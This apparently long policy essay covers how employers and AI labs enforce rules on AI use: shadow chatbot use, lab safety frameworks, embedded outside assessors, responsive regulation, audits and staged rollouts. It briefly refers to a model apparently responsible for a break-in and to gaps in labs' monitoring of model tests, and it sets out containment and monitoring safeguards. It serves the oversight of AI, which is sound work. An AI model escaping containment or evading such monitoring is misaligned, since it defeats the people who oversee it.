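Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously because the problem he describes also arises when a penalty is so harsh that managers won't apply it. If finding a dangerous capability means stopping work for months while rivals continue, the people running the tests have a strong reason not to find one. A milder rule that the company will apply could produce more honest tests.

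However, Anthropic could have dealt with that pressure by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Employees elsewhere could also use Kaplan's argument about competitors to justify ignoring internal policies. A researcher could make it when a rival team has skipped its safety documentation, and so could a bank employee whose colleagues all use ChatGPT. Two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient".

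Revising a rule openly is still better than quietly breaking it. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so employees knew which rule applied. But if a company can rewrite a rule just before it becomes burdensome, staff will learn to expect more rewrites. A lab could make its commitments more credible by requiring several months' notice before it weakens them.

Labs have also written separate documents to satisfy the law. Gallagher criticises Anthropic for publishing a thinner framework to comply with California's SB 53, while its more detailed policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) similarly said its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the relevant parts of its *Preparedness Framework*, which also contains practices that go beyond legal requirements. An employee who reports a breach of the voluntary document could therefore have less legal protection.

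The fines are too small to deter a lab. Gallagher cites reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million equals about 26 minutes of revenue. A lab that gained even a day by skipping a test would gain more than it paid, so the fine works as a price, like the one at the Israeli day-care centres.

### Pressure to ship

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a *New York Times* report partly reproduced in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The report says executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

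The employees are anonymous, and Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company. But the *New York Times* had seen the messages, and OpenAI has since confirmed that its monitoring did not cover all of its tests, so the warnings seem to have been correct as well as early. The reporting channel worked, since the warnings reached people with the power to act. Anonymous hotlines and promises of protection can't help when leaders hear a warning and decide to carry on.

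After the incident, OpenAI did delay major work for safety, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and putting its largest planned training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* quotes Andrew Freedman of the safety group Fathom, who thought the effort looked genuine but said that how long it lasted would depend partly on market pressure. The article also mentions that several senior safety staff had left and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which will bring in more people who want products released on schedule.

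Staff at both labs will probably learn more about how seriously their lab takes its policy from the next ordinary delay than from its response to a famous disaster. If a team asks for two more weeks to finish a test and gets them without having to argue, other teams will believe the lab means to follow the policy. A lab could record how often it grants such requests and how often it refuses them.

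### Outside assessors with a desk in the building

AI labs have mostly lacked a third party that reports on them, as employers report wages to the tax office. Governments can't fully fill that role yet. The Next Web points out that the EU requires companies to report serious incidents only after they have put a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only.

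Outside evaluators have examined labs' work before, but under conditions the labs set. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relied entirely on what Anthropic had written. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after its comments. But a reviewer who sees only a company's own report can't discover what the company has overlooked. Anthropic's February assessment didn't mention the contractor platforms, so someone reviewing it this way would have had no reason to ask about them.

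Both companies have since given outside assessors access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but can still require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access.

In November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. The dismissed researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to end its work with METR, but so far it has not.

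An embedded assessor gives senior leaders a second way to hear about a warning. Suppose a team tells senior leaders about half of the strange events it notices. If an assessor independently notices and reports 30% of those events, the chance that leaders hear about one rises from 50% to 65%. But this holds only if the assessor can see the events directly. An assessor who relies on the same team for information will mostly hear about events the team would have reported to leaders anyway.

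The agreed scope could be a serious limit, because companies will suggest that assessors look at what the company already considers risky. Anthropic did not consider its contractor platforms risky until it found the fault. Assessors should be able to choose some of what they inspect, as a tax office picks some returns to audit at random.

Redactions and delays matter less if outsiders can tell when a company has used them. An assessor could state how many passages the company removed and how long it held up the report. METR, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had made no redactions. A delay may be necessary, for instance while a lab fixes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but a fixed limit would stop the lab from holding up the report until after a product launch.

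Assessors also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. If OpenAI's staff believe that Korbak lost his job for how he communicated with METR, they may answer METR's questions as briefly as they can. The company could address this by stating in its information policy that an honest answer to an embedded assessor, within the agreed scope, is never a violation.

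## How should the tools be combined, and how would one know they work?

A deployer will probably do best if it narrows its rules and buys a good approved tool before it starts checking and punishing people. An AI lab should start with technical limits instead, because it needs to prevent even the first serious violation. Nobody appears to have tested either sequence as a whole, so an employer that tries one should use random audits as well as reports to measure violations.

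### Persuade first, escalate later

*Responsive Regulation* (Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, 1992) argues that a regulator should choose its response according to how people behave. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation in practice* (2020) describes the book's "enforcement pyramid". At the bottom, the regulator explains the rule and tries to persuade people to follow it. If that fails, the regulator moves up to warning letters and civil penalties, and finally to prosecution or the loss of a licence. Most cases should end at the bottom, because people know that the regulator is able and willing to escalate.

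Ivec and Braithwaite (2015), in *Applications of Responsive Regulatory Theory in Australia and Overseas*, advise regulators who have escalated enforcement to return to cooperation at the first opportunity. If defiance is widespread, they suggest checking whether people regard the rule itself as legitimate. An employer with 600 violators should probably review its rule before investigating the people who broke it.

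Unlike simple graduated sanctions, responsive regulation also considers what a person does after the violation. Suppose two employees each upload a client's file to a chatbot for the second time. One tells the security team and helps delete the file, while the other wipes the browser history. An employer using responsive regulation would treat them differently.

### Australia's compliance model

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) adopted this approach in 1998 and called it the Compliance Model. Valerie Braithwaite writes in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation* (2007) that the ATO needed the public's cooperation because it was about to introduce a goods and services tax. Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and the US state of Pennsylvania later adapted the model.

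The ATO first tried the Compliance Model on small building firms, where tradespeople often did weekend work for undeclared cash. Its audits had sometimes taken months. The new "real time reviews" usually covered only the previous three months of a firm's records, and officers used them to teach bookkeeping as well as to find errors. If officers found a large discrepancy, they invited the owner to correct earlier tax returns, but they could still refer deliberate evasion for audit or prosecution. The ATO carried out 7,515 of these reviews in two years, as Shover, Job and Carroll (2001) report in *Organisational Capacity for Responsive Regulation*.

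We don't know whether the building firms paid more tax as a result. The ATO moved many of the staff to the new goods and services tax before the researchers had finished. No more than 5% of the firms they contacted agreed to an interview, and those were probably the more honest ones.

The officers had doubts about the model. Of the 84 who answered a survey, 71.8% thought fear of penalties was a more important reason to pay tax than conscience. Many preferred the gentler reviews to audits, but they worried that the ATO would prosecute too few people for the threat to work. Some complained that their bosses had imposed a consultative model on them without properly consulting them.

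More recent figures partly support the worry about prosecutions. Public Accountant's *IPA National Congress hears ATO plan to shrink small business "tax gap"* reports that Australian small businesses paid 82.6 cents of every dollar they owed in tax in 2022–23. The gap appears to have widened after the authorities became more lenient about late payments during the pandemic. But the pandemic also left many firms short of cash, so leniency may explain only part of the change.

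Evidence from other regulators is also limited. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) describes a review that began with more than 1,000 articles citing the book on responsive regulation and found only 30 that directly measured how well the whole strategy performed. The reviewer, Jeroen van der Heijden, concluded that it is still unknown whether responsive regulation works better on average than the alternatives.

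Regulators seldom seem to do what the theory says. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them during investigations. They found little sign that the regulator was lenient when firms cooperated and tough when they were defiant. Where it was, there was a little evidence that firms behaved better, though their attitudes didn't change. A gentler version, based on restorative justice, seemed to improve attitudes but not behaviour. An employer that relies on friendly conversations might therefore make staff like the policy more without getting them to follow it better.

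A recent field experiment also suggests that persuasion is weaker when no threat is visible. For *Sending a Message*, Short, Toffel and colleagues (2026) worked with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on a rarely enforced rule that requires building contractors to get a certificate for working safely around lead paint. They randomly assigned Californian contractors to groups of about 5,000, sent each group a different letter or none, and counted new certificates four months later.

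| Letter | Contractors who got certified |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2% |
| Information about the rule | 4.0% |
| Information and a warning about inspections | 4.8% |
| Information and an appeal to protect people's health | 3.3% |
| Information and the business benefits | 2.5% |

The warning worked best overall, but it outperformed plain information only among contractors who had never been certified. Over 95% of contractors ignored each version. This supports mentioning the penalties from the start, even if an employer hopes to use persuasion in nearly every case.

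### When escalation looks arbitrary

The main criticism of responsive regulation is that it can treat people differently for the same conduct. *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* (Mascini and Van Wijk, 2009) found that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and that the people they inspected tended to find them more coercive than the inspectors intended. Similarly, an employee may feel coerced by a conversation about chatbot logs that a manager meant as friendly advice.

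In Australia, tax advisers have criticised the ATO for treating willing taxpayers as if they were defiant. Austaxpolicy summarises a 2024 article about three people who went to free tax clinics. One, who had stopped working because of a disability, asked to defer a student loan repayment. The ATO refused without giving a reason, then agreed after the clinic objected and sent the same information again. These cases were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they can't show how common it is.

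Freedman (2011), in *Responsive Regulation, Risk, and Rules*, argues that tax offices need legal safeguards when they use this approach, because otherwise people won't see it as fair and it will fail. Valerie Braithwaite responds to demands for fixed rules by arguing that consistent decisions can still be ill-informed and unfair. Both are right, but an employer has more reason to worry about inconsistency, since most office staff in PagerDuty's survey already believed leaders got special treatment.

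A company can reduce the problem by fixing the penalty steps in advance and letting managers depart from them only to be more lenient. The Dutch food authority later fixed its steps in a similar way. Dutch News' *Food safety body hands out more fines for bad food* (2018) reports that a business that ignored a warning would now get a fine rather than another warning. An employer could publish its steps, let managers choose a milder one if somebody reported the violation or repaired the damage, and require them to write down why. Only a panel could choose a harsher one. After a year without violations, the employee would return to the bottom step.

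The employer also has to be honest about why it is checking. Valerie Braithwaite describes research by Vivienne Waller on Australian Taxation Office (ATO) officers who visited used-car dealers, supposedly to check their business registration. The dealers didn't believe this, because the government already had the information, and the officers weren't sure whether to look for signs of evasion as well. When the ATO acted on suspicions from the visits, it undermined the cooperation the visits were meant to build. A company that says it reads chatbot logs only to choose better tools would undermine cooperation in the same way if it used the logs to discipline someone.

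### Four policies at one company

Suppose a deployer has 1,000 staff, of whom 600 use unapproved AI tools. It is considering four policies:

- A ban, with a rare dismissal as an example to others.
- Monitoring alone, with a warning for everyone it catches.
- An amnesty alone, after which the ban continues as before.
- A sequence of narrower rules, a good approved tool, a short amnesty, logging, and then small, consistent sanctions on the few rules that matter most.

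To compare them fairly, we should count something that all four forbid. Narrower rules would otherwise look successful merely because they forbid less. The comparison below therefore counts only uploads of confidential data to unapproved tools. It makes these assumptions:

- Each of the 600 deliberately makes two such uploads a month, all from work laptops at first. That is 1,200 uploads. The other 400 staff make none.
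- Staff also make 40 uploads a month by accident from their laptops, whatever the policy.
- A deliberate upload saves $20 worth of effort. Doing it on a private phone, which the company can't see, causes $5 worth of trouble. Three uploads in ten involve files too large to move to a phone.
- Under the ban and the amnesty, the company dismisses one person a year, which costs that person $50,000.
- Logging catches 25% of uploads from laptops. Each one it catches leads to a warning that costs the employee $100.
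- The approved tool suits 500 of the 600 users. For them, an unapproved tool is worth only an extra $3 per upload. For the other 100 it is still worth $20.
- Reporting an accident causes $10 worth of embarrassment. Under the sequence, people who report an accident get no warning. Under the other policies they face the usual penalty, except during the amnesty. Staff notice half of their accidents.
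- A quarter of the 600 come forward during an amnesty.
- People do whatever leaves them better off on average, and duty plays no part.

| Policy | Confidential uploads a month | Self-reports a month | Disclosures during the amnesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with rare dismissals | 1,240 | 0 | None held |
| Monitoring alone | 880 | 0 | None held |
| Amnesty alone | 1,240 | 0 | 150 |
| Sequence | 180 | 20 | 150 |

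The ban fails because only one of the 14,880 uploads a year leads to a dismissal, so each uploader loses about $3 on average, far less than the $20 they gain. The company learns about some old leaks through the amnesty, but afterwards nobody has a reason to stop uploading.

Monitoring makes an upload from a laptop cost $25 on average (25% of $100), so nobody does it deliberately. But staff can still gain $15 by using their phones. The company prevents the 360 uploads that are too large to move to a phone, while the other 840 continue on phones, where it can't see them. Logged uploads would fall by 97%, from 1,240 to 40, but actual uploads would fall by only 29%.

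Under the sequence, 500 people stop because the extra $3 they would gain is less than the $5 of trouble on a phone or the $25 risk on a laptop. The 100 people whose work the approved tool doesn't suit still make 140 uploads a month on their phones. People also start to report their accidents, since reporting costs them $10 and staying silent costs $25 on average.

The tool and the logging depend on each other in this model. If the company bought the tool but never checked or punished anyone, the 500 would keep uploading for the extra $3. Real people probably wouldn't calculate so exactly, and many would switch because the approved tool was already open on their screen.

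The approved tool should also come before enforcement, because it reduces the number of violations the company has to catch. When uploading from a laptop gains the user $20, the company has to catch and punish 20% of uploads, or 248 cases a month, to make it unprofitable. Once the tool has reduced the gain to $3 for most users, catching 3%, or about 37 cases a month, is enough to deter them. A company with few investigators could handle 37 cases but not 248, just as the company in the earlier example could deter at most 160 violators. The amnesty should come after the tool and before the logging, so that people have something to switch to and a reason to come forward before the checks begin.

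### What would change the ranking?

The result depends most on the quality of the approved tool. If the 500 still value unapproved tools at more than an extra $5 per upload, they too will move to their phones. The sequence then leaves 880 uploads a month, the same as monitoring alone, and the company has paid for a tool that made no difference to the 500.

The amnesty could make the sequence worse than monitoring alone at preventing uploads. Suppose 100 of the 400 people who had obeyed the ban see their colleagues forgiven, feel foolish, and start using unapproved tools on their phones. They add 140 uploads a month, bringing the total to 1,020. Monitoring alone would then prevent more uploads, although the sequence would still produce more reports.

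Whether staff have their phones at work matters nearly as much. At a secure site where staff hand in their phones at the door, monitoring alone would stop every deliberate upload, and so would the sequence. Only the 40 accidents would remain in either case. Monitoring would be cheaper, but it would slow the staff's work and still produce no reports.

The sequence still works if managers are somewhat lenient. If they let off half the people caught in the logs, an upload from a laptop costs only $12.50 on average. Large files are then worth uploading again under monitoring alone, which achieves nothing because the total returns to 1,240. Under the sequence, the total rises only to 240. But if managers warn fewer than 40% of the people they catch, staying silent costs less than the $10 embarrassment of reporting, and people stop reporting.

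Nobody has measured most of these quantities, so a company should use its own estimates in the comparison. It can learn the most important one with little effort by asking a few dozen heavy users to try the approved tool for two weeks, then asking what they would still use their old tool for.

### How an AI lab should change the sequence

A lab has fewer violations than this deployer, but each can do far more harm. If the average confidential upload causes $500 of damage, 1,240 a month cost the deployer about $7.4 million a year. If a lab has two serious containment breaches a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected cost is $20 million a year.

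A lab therefore can't begin with persuasion and wait to see whether it works. Ivec and Braithwaite accept this exception, writing that if somebody is discharging toxic waste into a river, the regulator should act at once to prevent further harm. A lab can act at once and still be patient with its staff if it deals with the training run and the person separately. It should stop the run immediately, as OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule requires when nobody can rule out a breach, and then calmly find out why it happened.

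| How the lab should respond | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical limits | A model reaching the internet, someone copying unreleased weights, a training run starting without approved safety documents or with its monitoring off |
| Protected reporting | Accidental breaches, near misses, misread alarms, forgotten tests, doubts about a safety case |
| No leniency | Faking a test result, deliberately disabling a safeguard, stealing weights, retaliating against someone who reported a problem |

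Technical limits suit rules that a computer can check and that people rarely need to break. If researchers need an exception every week, they will build a way around the limit. The lab should give them a quick way to get official exceptions, which a second person approves and which expire automatically. The engineer in the earlier example, who opened a connection out of a sandbox and forgot to close it, would then have done no lasting damage.

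Protected reporting suits mistakes and judgements that no software can recognise, such as why someone misread an alarm.

The list of acts that never receive leniency should be short, because hardly anyone will confess to something on it. A researcher who fakes a test result and regrets it has nothing to gain by confessing. The lab has to discover these acts through tamper-proof records and colleagues' reports, so it should protect witnesses even if they made honest mistakes in the same project. The list should also apply to senior executives, because an executive who orders a team to switch off its monitoring disables a safeguard just as deliberately as an engineer who does it alone.

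A lab may hesitate to dismiss a researcher whom it can't easily replace, and staff will know this. For serious carelessness that isn't on the list, it could instead bar the person for three months from starting training runs or approving safety documents. This prevents a repeat without losing the researcher's knowledge. People outside the product team should make the decision, since that team would suffer most from the delay.

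Giving safety reviews enough time and staff does for a lab what a good approved tool does elsewhere. If a review takes three weeks and the launch plan allows one, the team has to either delay the launch or break the procedure. A lab should add reviewers or change its launch dates before it punishes anyone for a rushed safety case.

### Counting violations that nobody reports

As in aviation, a rise in reports can mean either more honesty or more incidents. Tax offices have a similar problem, because a count of people caught leaves out successful evaders. They ordinarily audit people who look suspicious, which tells them little about everyone else, so many also audit some taxpayers at random.

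The Australian National Audit Office reports that the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) randomly audits about 545 people a year out of more than 11.5 million who don't run a business. That is too few for a precise yearly estimate, so the ATO combines results from two or three years.

The Australian Taxation Office (ATO) also assumes that its auditors miss some errors. Its *Methodology for estimating the individuals not in business income gap* explains how it scales up the errors auditors found to the whole group, then adds an estimate of those they missed. For 2023–24, this estimate was A$5.2 billion out of a total of A$17.7 billion, and it included wages that employers had hidden. After subtracting what people disclosed voluntarily and what the ATO corrected, the gap was 7.0% of the tax due, with a margin of error from 5.6% to 8.3%.

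A company could do the same with documents. Suppose its staff produce 20,000 a month. An auditor picks 500 at random, asks each author how they made the document and looks at earlier drafts. The company promises not to discipline anyone for their answers. To learn how much the auditor misses, it has volunteers produce documents with an unapproved tool and made-up data. The auditor recognises 60% of these, so the company divides the number of violations found by 0.6 to estimate the true number in the sample.

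The company then introduces its new policy, and reports rise from 12 a month to 30. The audits could reveal two very different situations:

| | Before | After, if people are more honest | After, if there are more violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| Violations found in 500 documents | 18 | 3 | 45 |
| Corrected for what the auditor missed | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| Estimate for all 20,000 documents | 1,200 | 200 | 3,000 |
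| Share of violations reported | 1% | 15% | 1% |

With 500 documents audited, sampling error alone means the true number of violations before the change could be anywhere from about 760 to 1,870. In the more honest case, the number afterwards could be from about 70 to 580. The ranges don't overlap, so the company can be fairly confident that violations fell. It would need to audit many more documents to be confident about a fall from 1,200 to 900.

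Some authors will lie to the auditor despite the promise, probably more often than the volunteers, who had nothing to hide. A yearly list experiment, which lets people admit to a violation without identifying themselves, would provide a separate check. If its estimate of violations stays high while the audits find fewer, staff have probably learned what to tell the auditor.

Random audits are less useful for a lab's worst violations because those violations are rare. If a lab inspects the records of 300 training runs and finds no breach, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. A lab can measure honesty more directly by planting harmless problems, such as a fake password in a test environment or a safety document with a page missing. If it plants 20 and staff report 14, the reporting rate for such problems is about 70%. The lab should tell staff in advance that it does this, or they may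 feel tricked.

### Introducing the policy one group at a time

Even an accurately measured fall in violations may not be due to the new policy. A newspaper might have reported a leak at a competitor, or the unapproved chatbot might have become more expensive. A company can separate the policy's effect from such causes by introducing the policy to teams at different times, in random order.

Suppose the company has 40 teams of 25 people and randomly divides the teams into four groups of ten. The first group gets the approved tool and the logging in March, the second in May, the third in July and the last in September. The company audits documents from all four groups throughout.

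By the end of April, violations have fallen from 6% of documents to 2% in the first group, and from 6% to 5% in the three groups still waiting. Something other than the policy probably caused that one-point fall, and it would have affected the first group too. The policy therefore reduced violations by about three percentage points rather than four. If the second group improves in May and the third in July, coincidence is unlikely to be the explanation.

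The company should introduce the narrower rules, the amnesty and the reporting protections to all employees at once. It would be unfair to forgive one accountant and discipline another for the same act only because they work in different teams. The experiment would then measure the effect of the tool and the logging.

It could also give half the teams in each group the tool a month before the logging, and the other half the logging first. If the four-policy comparison is right, violations in the logging-first teams should fall much more in the logs than in the audits, because people will have moved to their phones.

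The groups will influence each other. Someone in a waiting team may borrow a colleague's access to the new tool, which would make the policy look less effective than it is. Putting teams that work closely together in the same group reduces this. People in a team also copy each other, so 25 colleagues provide less evidence than 25 strangers. With 500 audits a month, each group would get only 125, and an auditor might find four or five violations in a group before the change. The company would need to audit more documents during the rollout or combine the results of all the steps before drawing a conclusion.

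A lab shouldn't stagger the rollout of its containment rules across teams, since that would deliberately leave some teams without a safeguard. It could stagger a new reporting form or reviewer training, although with only eight or ten teams, one unusual team could determine the result.

The ATO also runs randomised trials of its compliance strategies, but the Australian National Audit Office found that the ATO had set no specific targets for them and so couldn't determine how much they had helped to reduce the tax gap. Before its rollout, a company should write down the result it expects and what it will change if that doesn't happen. For example, it could decide that if audits still find more than half the original number of violations three months after a group gets the new tool, it will ask those teams what the tool can't do before increasing any penalty.
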